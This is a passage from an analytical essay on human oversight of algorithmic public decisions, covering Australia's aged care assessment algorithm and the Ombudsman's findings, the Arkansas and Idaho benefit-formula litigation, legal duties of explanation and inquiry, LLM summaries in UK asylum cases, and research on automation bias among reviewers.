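Under this arrangement, an assessor can advise that the IAT is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. A delegate in the department may accept the advice and allow what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". The delegate acts for the System Governor, the office responsible for running the aged care system. The arrangement gives people the final decision only in cases that reach the System Governor. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the plan, saying that the System Governor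 would make the final decision and people would again be making decisions about people.

The government has also changed the system for whole groups. The charity MND Australia complained in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the tool was harming people with motor neurone disease. The disease can progress within weeks, so an accurate description of someone's abilities may soon be out of date. At a press conference in August, transcribed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026), Rae listed a measure on the disease and a rapid review of the priority mechanism among the adjustments already announced. He had said in June that he was not satisfied with that mechanism.

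A change of this kind applies even to people who never complain, but it depends on someone recognising the group. People with an unusual mixture of common problems have no national charity to speak for them, as people with motor neurone disease do.

### The Ombudsman's report

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a formal investigation, which found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had introduced the IAT without a meaningful risk assessment. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, the automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. One recommendation called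 for plain-language explanations, publication of the algorithms and a route to review. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. Both may have been right, since the equations were simple enough for an expert to read but the public couldn't see them.

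The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. If they can, they will be able to check the calculations and see which answers affect the results most. They would still need other evidence to judge whether the resulting level of care is enough.

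The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people had received a wrong one. Ruston says that the tool consistently under-assesses older people, and Rae says that it is more accurate than the old system, but neither has an error rate to support the claim. The department should have produced one before it removed the override. It is much better placed to do so than its critics because it has the assessments and could ask independent clinicians to examine a random sample of the same people.

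The most important of the ten recommendations was that Parliament should let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The Weekly Times reports that the government accepted six recommendations, and this one is not among them. EconoTimes reports that the department only noted it. Rae said that the department had accepted the others "at least in principle", and that the Ombudsman had written the report before some of the changes took effect.

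The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and is due to publish the findings and table them in Parliament in the first half of 2027, several months after the escalation route opens.

### Override, escalation and reassessment

Rae calls escalation and override "importantly different", though he argues that his approach is consistent with the Ombudsman's. The table compares escalation and override with reassessment, in which an assessor collects new answers and runs the same algorithm again.

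| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | Who may miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override in the Senate bill | The assessor | The assessor | People whose assessor overlooks the error or defers to the algorithm |
| Override recommended by the Ombudsman | The assessment delegate | The same delegate | People whose problem is hard to see from the completed assessment |
| Escalation, from 11 January 2027 | The assessor, by advising that the IAT is unsuitable | A delegate in the department | People without complex conditions, and anyone whose assessor does not refer them |
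| Reassessment | Usually the older person, when her needs change | The algorithm, using the new answers | People whose answers were already right but whom the algorithm fits badly |

The route that would help depends on what went wrong. If Mrs Pryor lived in Australia and her assessor had mistakenly recorded that she could bathe without help, either a correction or a reassessment would be enough. If she had several rare conditions that the IAT couldn't describe, then from January her assessor could escalate the case.

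But suppose every answer was accurate, her arthritis was ordinary, and the algorithm gave too little weight to a condition that varies from day to day. There would be no error to correct, and a reassessment would return the same level. Her assessor might consider escalating the case, but arthritis and a few falls are not unusual at 82. Only an override would clearly let someone who knew about her mornings act on that knowledge.

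Healthed cites media reports of people whose funding fell after reassessment under the new system, even though their needs had increased. Someone who suspects that her level is too low may hesitate to ask for another assessment because the same algorithm could reduce her funding.

Under escalation, a second person must agree before an assessor's correction takes effect. Suppose the algorithm places 100 people too low and assessors notice the problem in 60 cases. With an override, the assessors could correct all 60. With escalation, they might refer only 30, because the criteria are narrow and a referral takes work, and the department might accept 20. The other 40 people would still be placed too low because assessors could not themselves correct results they had seen were wrong.

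These figures are invented, and they leave out the people an assessor would wrongly move up. A central team could reject those requests, treat similar cases alike and notice when many referrals pointed to the same fault. A distressed family would also find it harder to pressure a central team than an assessor in their home. But the team would belong to the department that chose the algorithm and pays for the care, and it might never meet the applicant.

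Rae expects about half a million assessments this year. If the algorithm were wrong in only one case in 50, that would affect 10,000 people, and a route designed for a very small number of exceptional cases would not reach most of them. Until someone measures the error rate, the government can't know how many cases the route needs to handle.

The Ombudsman's version of the override is probably the best of these options. It would give the power to a delegate who did not conduct the interview and has less reason to please the family. It would also set a test that others could check. It would work better if the delegate had to read the assessor's notes and speak to her before rejecting her advice. Assessors who meet people with unusual needs would then have someone nearby with the authority to help.

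### Plans for disability support

Australia may soon face the same choice in another programme. Healthed reports that the National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided planning, which critics call "robo-planning". The planning tools would generate a person's budget after an assessment of their support needs.

People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments*, a statement on the August motion, warns the government not to repeat the harm in the disability scheme. Disabilities vary at least as much as the needs of older people, and a budget may have to last through decades of changing circumstances, so the case for letting someone depart from a generated budget is at least as strong as in aged care. Writing that power into the scheme at the start would be easier than restoring it after people had received the wrong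 budgets.

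## What the reviewer sees and understands

An officer who can replace five hours of care with ten still has to know when to do so. He needs to see the recorded answers, the points table and the facts that the software never processed, such as Mrs Pryor's bad mornings. He also needs to be told if the table tends to underrate the needs of people with arthritis. In Arkansas and Idaho, the people who assessed care at home or heard appeals about it lacked much of this information.

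### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgement

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set the hours of home help for disabled people on low incomes, commonly up to 56 a week, according to Midpage (2017), a legal research service. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged this programme with one for frail older people and began using an algorithm to set the hours. A nurse still visited and asked 286 questions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but only about 60 of them affected the hours. The algorithm used those answers to sort people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours.

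Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of care a week. Her condition had not improved when an assessor visited in 2016, but the algorithm cut her to 32 hours. By Dobbs's account, the assessor didn't seem to understand why either. Others who later sued said they had lost 43 per cent of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Midpage's summary of the harms includes going without food, lying in soiled clothing and a greater risk of falls.

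The state said that the old system invited favouritism and that many people gained hours under the new one. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led the development of the algorithm, argued that it shared out limited care on the basis of research. He didn't think people had to understand it, and pointed out that his washing machine wasn't simple either. But nobody in Arkansas could tell from "32 hours" whether the algorithm had worked properly, the way anyone can tell from the clothes whether a washing machine has.

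Kevin De Liban, then a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas and later a co-author of *Rethinking the Loop*, represented 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs in a federal lawsuit. In court he asked Fries to work out her category himself from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Fries later reported that this had adversely affected about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, although he considered the choice between the two versions marginal and would not call it an error. The supplier had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

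A nurse could not have found either fault by checking her answers, because the answers were right. To find them, she would have needed the rule as its designers intended it and a way to work through it by hand. In another case, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems. This was true because he was an amputee, but only someone who had met him could have seen what was wrong with the answer.

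The courts ruled on narrower grounds than these failures might suggest. In November 2016 a federal judge found that Arkansas had not given people adequate notice of the change. *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016) reports that the ruling protected more than 7,000 people. But Jacobs lost her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Justia, 2016). The state improved its notices and resumed using the algorithm.

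Seven beneficiaries, including Bradley Ledgerwood, then sued in a state court. They argued that the department's public notice of the new rule had not mentioned the change in method. The court temporarily protected their hours in February 2017, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018 the lower court barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

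None of this gave people a right to have a nurse decide. During the litigation, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that paid for the care, told Arkansas that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The lower court held the department in contempt for issuing an emergency rule. The Supreme Court reversed that finding, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who fought the first algorithm, says that the replacement also used algorithms and found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care.

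The Arkansas case is therefore strong evidence that secrecy lets errors persist, but weaker evidence for going back to nurses' discretion, since nobody measured how accurate the nurses had been.

### Idaho's budget formula

When Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, it told them the reasons were "trade secrets". The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, sued. According to its page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an injunction forced the state to publish the formula. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments. A reviewer could follow every step of this simple arithmetic without knowing whether $3,190.68 was the right amount to subtract for her age.

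The amounts came from poor data. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, the state began with 3,512 records and had to discard most of them. Some didn't match anyone in its systems, others lacked an assessment of the person's needs, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The state built the formula from the remaining 733, about 21 per cent, and argued that this was still a statistically adequate sample. The judge replied that so many known errors pointed to substantial unknown ones and a lack of quality control.

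State officials estimated that the formula gave inadequate budgets to between 10 and 15 per cent of the programme's roughly 3,600 participants, or 360 to 540 people. The state had never checked the actual number, and it had not recalibrated the formula each year although it knew it should.

Idaho had once let staff reconsider individual budgets, a process it later abolished. They raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. That is a striking result from the state's own staff, though, as with Australia's reviews, it is not an error rate.

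In the appeals that remained, hearing officers had to rule on a score without seeing how the assessor had reached it. Assessors scored people's abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the answers but couldn't copy them or use the booklet at a hearing, because its publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would be coached. The judge found that this violated due process, and suggested a protective order that would allow the relevant pages at hearings without making them public.

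The court also held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and told the state to improve it and test it regularly. This went well beyond the Arkansas rulings, which concerned notice. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that a judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement in October 2016. Publishing a formula doesn't reveal whether the data behind it is poor, which also matters for the Australian aged care tool that the Ombudsman called a "black box".

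### Explaining the logic

European law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment of her creditworthiness. The credit agency cited trade secrets and would not explain the assessment in detail.

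The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

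This right belongs to the applicant, but an explanation good enough for her would also help the officer who reviews her case. If the explanation is "A different answer about bathing would have given you ten hours", Mrs Pryor knows what to dispute and the officer knows where to look. Neither can tell from it whether bathing deserves so many points.

An American court had been much more tolerant of secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his scores from COMPAS, commercial software that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS kept secret how the software weighted different factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and partly because the judge had other reasons for it.

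The court did bar judges from using such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that contain the scores to carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that studies have raised questions about whether they rate minority offenders too highly.

Those warnings about known errors are hard for a judge to use. A judge who reads that the software may overestimate some defendants' risk can't tell whether it has done so for the defendant in court, or by how much. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

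### The duty to inquire

British public law requires officials to find out what they need to know before they decide. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and the council in Tameside, near Manchester. Newly elected councillors wanted to keep their selective grammar schools, and the minister ordered them to go ahead with comprehensive schools instead. He doubted that they could choose pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to help. But he hadn't established whether the council could manage without the teachers, and the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it.

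Samiul Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (UK Constitutional Law Association, 2 December 2026) that this duty applies to officials who rely on AI recommendations. (He is not Aziz Huq, the Chicago professor who argued for a right to a better machine decision.) Samiul Huq writes that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is needed depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

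The argument matters because the UK's Article 22C safeguards don't apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if software strongly influenced the result. The *Tameside* duty would still apply.

Its weakness is that courts leave authorities a lot of discretion. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because an official who relies heavily on a recommendation without knowing anything about its reliability may be acting irrationally.

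That would probably catch an agency that never asked for an error rate. It might not catch one that accepted a weak evaluation from its supplier, so Craig's worry seems justified. The duty becomes more important the wider an official's discretion, as the Court of Appeal said in 2019. If an official must apply a fixed table, the duty would do more good earlier, when someone decides whether to adopt the table.

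Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion the digital rights group commissioned, applies the duty to two AI tools the Home Office uses in asylum cases. The lawyers conclude that the duty is "heightened" because a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture. In their view, the Home Office should measure how often the tools are inaccurate, assess their effect on the quality of decisions, test for bias, consider alternatives and keep monitoring. A department can do this on behalf of all its caseworkers, which is more realistic than expecting each of them to audit a language model.

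### Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

Experiments have mostly failed to show that reviewers are better at spotting a bad recommendation when they can see the reasons for it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. People had help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

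Biased AI can mislead professionals too. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, which should have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The difference between the two reductions was small enough to be due to chance.

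Explanations do help in some tasks. In five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld conclude more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer.

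This fits later work on language models, which can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect ones when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In another 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

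Most of these participants were doing short tasks with a known right answer, and nobody's home care depended on their decisions. A caseworker has more experience and more at stake, but also has other cases waiting. Still, the results suggest what to put on the officer's screen. "Score reduced because the applicant bathes with equipment" explains the result but gives him nothing to check. A link from the answer about bathing to the assessor's note about the bad mornings would let him see that the answer was incomplete.

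### When software also writes the summary

That link matters more if the officer no longer reads the notes. Asylum interviews in the UK can produce transcripts of 50 pages or more, and the Home Office now uses a language model to summarise them for the officials who decide the claims. In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the tool had become operational (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). The department describes it as an aid because it doesn't recommend an outcome, but it influences which facts an official notices.

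The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots in 2024. Officials with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster. The evaluation compared 334 cases that officials logged with the summary tool and 95 without it. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, and the officials interviewed did not feel that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

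But technical specialists had read every summary first. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot can't show whether the officials would have noticed the faults in those summaries. Even after this screening, 23 per cent of the users surveyed, or about six of 26, were not fully confident in the summaries.

An MP asked what the department was doing to stop faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers as the tool came into use. Norris answered that officials must read all the evidence before deciding and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention specialists screening each summary. Language models have improved much since 2024, so the live tool may well make fewer mistakes, but Open Rights Group found no published information on checks made after the pilot.

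The lawyers see a contradiction in requiring officials to read the whole transcript while expecting summaries to save time. Summaries may still save some time, since some users said that the summary refreshed their memory, and an official returning to a case may find the right passages faster with one. But the same official could also skip the transcript on a busy day.

The pilot version gave no references to the transcript, which makes checking harder than it needs to be. The Home Office says the designers left them out to keep the tool technically simpler. Users of the companion tool, which searches information about applicants' home countries, said it gave sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of queries. Open Rights Group suggests an index as an alternative. It might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as describing torture, and the official would then read those paragraphs.

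Even an official who reads a summary carefully cannot see some of its faults. Sam Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made a male and a female version of each, and had several language models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 described the men and women alike, but Google's Gemma mentioned physical and mental health problems more often for men. Newer models may not share this bias, but an officer who sees only the summary for "Mrs Pryor" cannot know that the same record would have produced a summary suggesting greater need for "Mr Pryor". Only someone who tests many records can find this bias and warn the officer.

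If the software that writes the summary also recommends the outcome, the summary can hide an error in the recommendation. Suppose a language model overlooks the bad mornings, describes Mrs Pryor as "independent with equipment" and recommends five hours. The officer compares the recommendation with the summary and finds that they agree. He can award ten hours and take as long as he needs to decide, but both documents leave out the bad mornings. Nevada's planned tool for unemployment appeals carries this risk if referees rely on its account of a hearing instead of the transcript.

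The applicant would notice at once if a summary left something out. Asylum seekers in the pilot were not told about the summaries, and the department said it would not tell them after the rollout either, because officials still had to review the full transcript. Open Rights Group's lawyers think this is probably unlawful, and that fairness requires showing people the text. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found more generally, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights. Showing Mrs Pryor a one-page summary before the officer decides would take very little effort, and she would see that it left out her mornings.

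## How people respond to a machine's recommendation

The officer handling Mrs Pryor's case may have read about her bad mornings and have the power to award ten hours, yet still approve five because the software recommends five. This tendency is called automation bias. Psychologists first described it in aviation, where researchers could compare instrument readings with pilots' actions.

### Missed events and wrong prompts

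In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment that, according to Aviation Today (2000), should have alarmed cockpit designers. They had 80 students use a basic flight simulator. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching some gauges and a map. The students also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

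The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, the students obeyed 3.92 of these, and almost a quarter obeyed all six.

Skitka calls a missed event an omission error and a wrongly obeyed instruction a commission error. Mrs Pryor's officer would make an omission error if he left her notes unread because the software hadn't flagged her file. He would make a commission error if he read them but still entered five hours without a good reason.

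Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, so the aid prevented more mistakes than it caused. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy might not notice that its staff had stopped watching the gauges.

### Why people defer

People often estimate a quantity by starting from the first figure they see and adjusting it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If the officer reads the notes first, he might think Mrs Pryor needs nine or ten hours. If he sees the software's figure of five first, he might award six after reading the same notes, and he would feel that he had corrected the software.

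Timing seems to matter for doctors too. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when a language model's output contradicted it. But they were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early and came with little help in interpreting them.

A recommendation can also stop people from looking for other evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in the journal *Radiology*. When the AI incorrectly suggested that nothing was wrong, the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Their eyes also rested on the scans less often and for less time, which gave them less chance of finding a reason to disagree.

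People may not realise that they skipped a check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. If officials do the same, an officer could sincerely record that he had checked Mrs Pryor's notes against her score when he had not. Regulators who ask for records of human review should therefore prefer evidence that staff produce as they work, such as a question to the applicant, over an explanation written at the end.

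People also defer to a machine's recommendation because doing so lets them share the blame. In Skitka's experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on decision support in organisations, adds that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information.

An employer may not be able to make staff feel accountable by telling them that they will have to answer for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable, with no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Requiring the officer to sign Mrs Pryor's letter is therefore a doubtful way to make him check her file.

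### Experience, training and warnings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

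*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by radiologists' experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists rated most of those scans incorrectly.

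The drop probably overstates the harm the wrong suggestions did, because it is measured against scans where a right suggestion may have helped. A comparison with people who have no advice is fairer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that allowed this comparison. Correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below what the professionals managed with no advice.

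Other evidence on experience is mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents at two levels of training assessed written breast imaging cases. The more advanced residents had about a tenth the odds of automation bias, but the study included only about 20 residents, so the true effect could be far smaller. Among airline pilots, however, researchers have found that the more experienced were more prone to omission errors. Perhaps they had worked with reliable automation for so long that they saw checking as a waste of time. An officer who has spent years approving sound results could come to see it the same way.

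Skitka's second experiment tested the effects of training, reminders and an extra person on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. After ordinary training, students obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, obeyed 2.59, which is a third fewer but still more than two in five. The training did not reduce missed events.

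Telling students that they must verify every instruction, adding the word "Verify" to each one, and giving the student a partner made no reliable difference. The partners watched the same screen and also had sums to do, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from two people judging a case separately, as the EU's AI Act requires for biometric matches. But these findings give little reason to expect much from a reminder on the officer's screen. Providers would probably meet the Act's duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias more effectively by teaching people about specific errors.

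A warning may be more useful when it tells people which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average of three language models' assessments. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

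This is encouraging, especially compared with Wisconsin's general warnings about risk scores. But half of the recommendations were wrong, so there were far more mistakes to flag than there would be with a good system. The traffic light is also a machine recommendation, and if the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light would make the physician more confident in the wrong recommendation.

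### Distrust after a visible mistake

People can also trust software too little. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lost confidence in a statistical forecasting algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People who had seen the algorithm forecast often preferred the human, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

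*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats algorithm aversion and automation bias as opposing tendencies, and suggests that the type of task and the degree of automation indicate which will dominate. Early experience with a system probably matters too, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it strongly shapes later behaviour. An officer whose first ten results look sensible may stop checking, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment may have done. Another whose first result gives no care to a man who can't get out of bed may spend the next month changing scores that were right.

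One mistake is weak evidence of how often a system fails, but it can be strong evidence that the system will fail in similar cases. If the points table doesn't account for one applicant's bad mornings, it doesn't account for anyone else's either. The officer would be right to distrust it only for people whose abilities vary from day to day. Experiments in which people choose between a human and an algorithm for a whole task can't show whether people make this distinction.

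### Following advice that fits a prejudice

A person may follow a system's advice about some people and reject the same system's advice about others. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for adopting advice more readily because it matches a stereotype. In experiments in the Netherlands, they showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had.

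Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, because their participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. They compared two sources of advice, whereas Skitka compared people with and without an aid. Participants could have relied too much on both sources, so the finding doesn't contradict Skitka's.

In a second study, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or an expert. A third study, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made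 officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but untested. The studies therefore show that selective adherence can happen, but not that officials are generally prone to it.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a related bias in 2019 when they asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour using risk scores. The scores led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Green later cited this work in his criticism of human oversight policies, as evidence that advice can make people's predictions more accurate even though they still depart from it at the wrong times. The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not affect whether anyone was jailed, but real decision-makers could have the same bias.

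In Mrs Pryor's office, selective adherence would be very hard to detect without comparing many files. Suppose the officer suspects that poorer families exaggerate. He accepts a poorer applicant's low score without reading further, then searches a wealthier applicant's notes for a reason to raise her score. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, and the second might even look like exemplary oversight.

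### Overseeing a discriminatory system

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. The researchers, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They trained AI models on the results. Then they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one person from each of several pairs of these people, as applicants for jobs or loans, and paid the professionals according to how well an applicant they chose had done.

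Some of the professionals received recommendations from a model the researchers called fair, which ignored gender and nationality. Others used a "generic" model, which took account of both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest chose without AI. The professionals using the generic model read beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair one.

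Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair model did not favour women, but they were no less biased over nationality. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. This presumably reduced the effect of the generic model's discrimination, but they resisted the fair model just as much. Most would also have earned more by always following either model. Frequent disagreement with software is therefore poor evidence that people are correcting its faults.

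Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The second conclusion needs qualifying, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with none. The software therefore neither increased nor reduced the effect of their prejudices, but the biased model added a bias of its own.

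The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A bank that wants its staff to reject discriminatory recommendations would at least have to tell them that this is part of the job. It could also stop using gender and nationality in the model, which would not depend on staff noticing discrimination.

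### When deference is sensible

Accepting a recommendation is often right. Suppose the points table is right for 95 applicants in 100, and the officer would be right for 80 if he worked alone. If he accepts every result, five people get the wrong hours, but if he ignores the table, 20 do. His deference is harmful when he accepts one of the five wrong results despite having evidence that it is wrong.

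*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with the help of a system whose prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3 per cent). There were 12 recorded cases (0.2 per cent) of harm from a pathologist adopting the wrong prediction. The system's help improved accuracy more often than it reduced it, so relying on the system was sensible overall.

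The 12 cases are 10 per cent of the system's mistakes. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 90 per cent, since they might have got some of those cases wrong even without the system. The overall harm was small in large part because the system was rarely wrong. If it had made ten times as many mistakes and pathologists had responded to them in the same way, there would have been about 120 harmful adoptions.

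Good reliance therefore means accepting advice that corrects one's own mistake and rejecting advice that would introduce a new one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answers with the sources it cited and could change their own answers.

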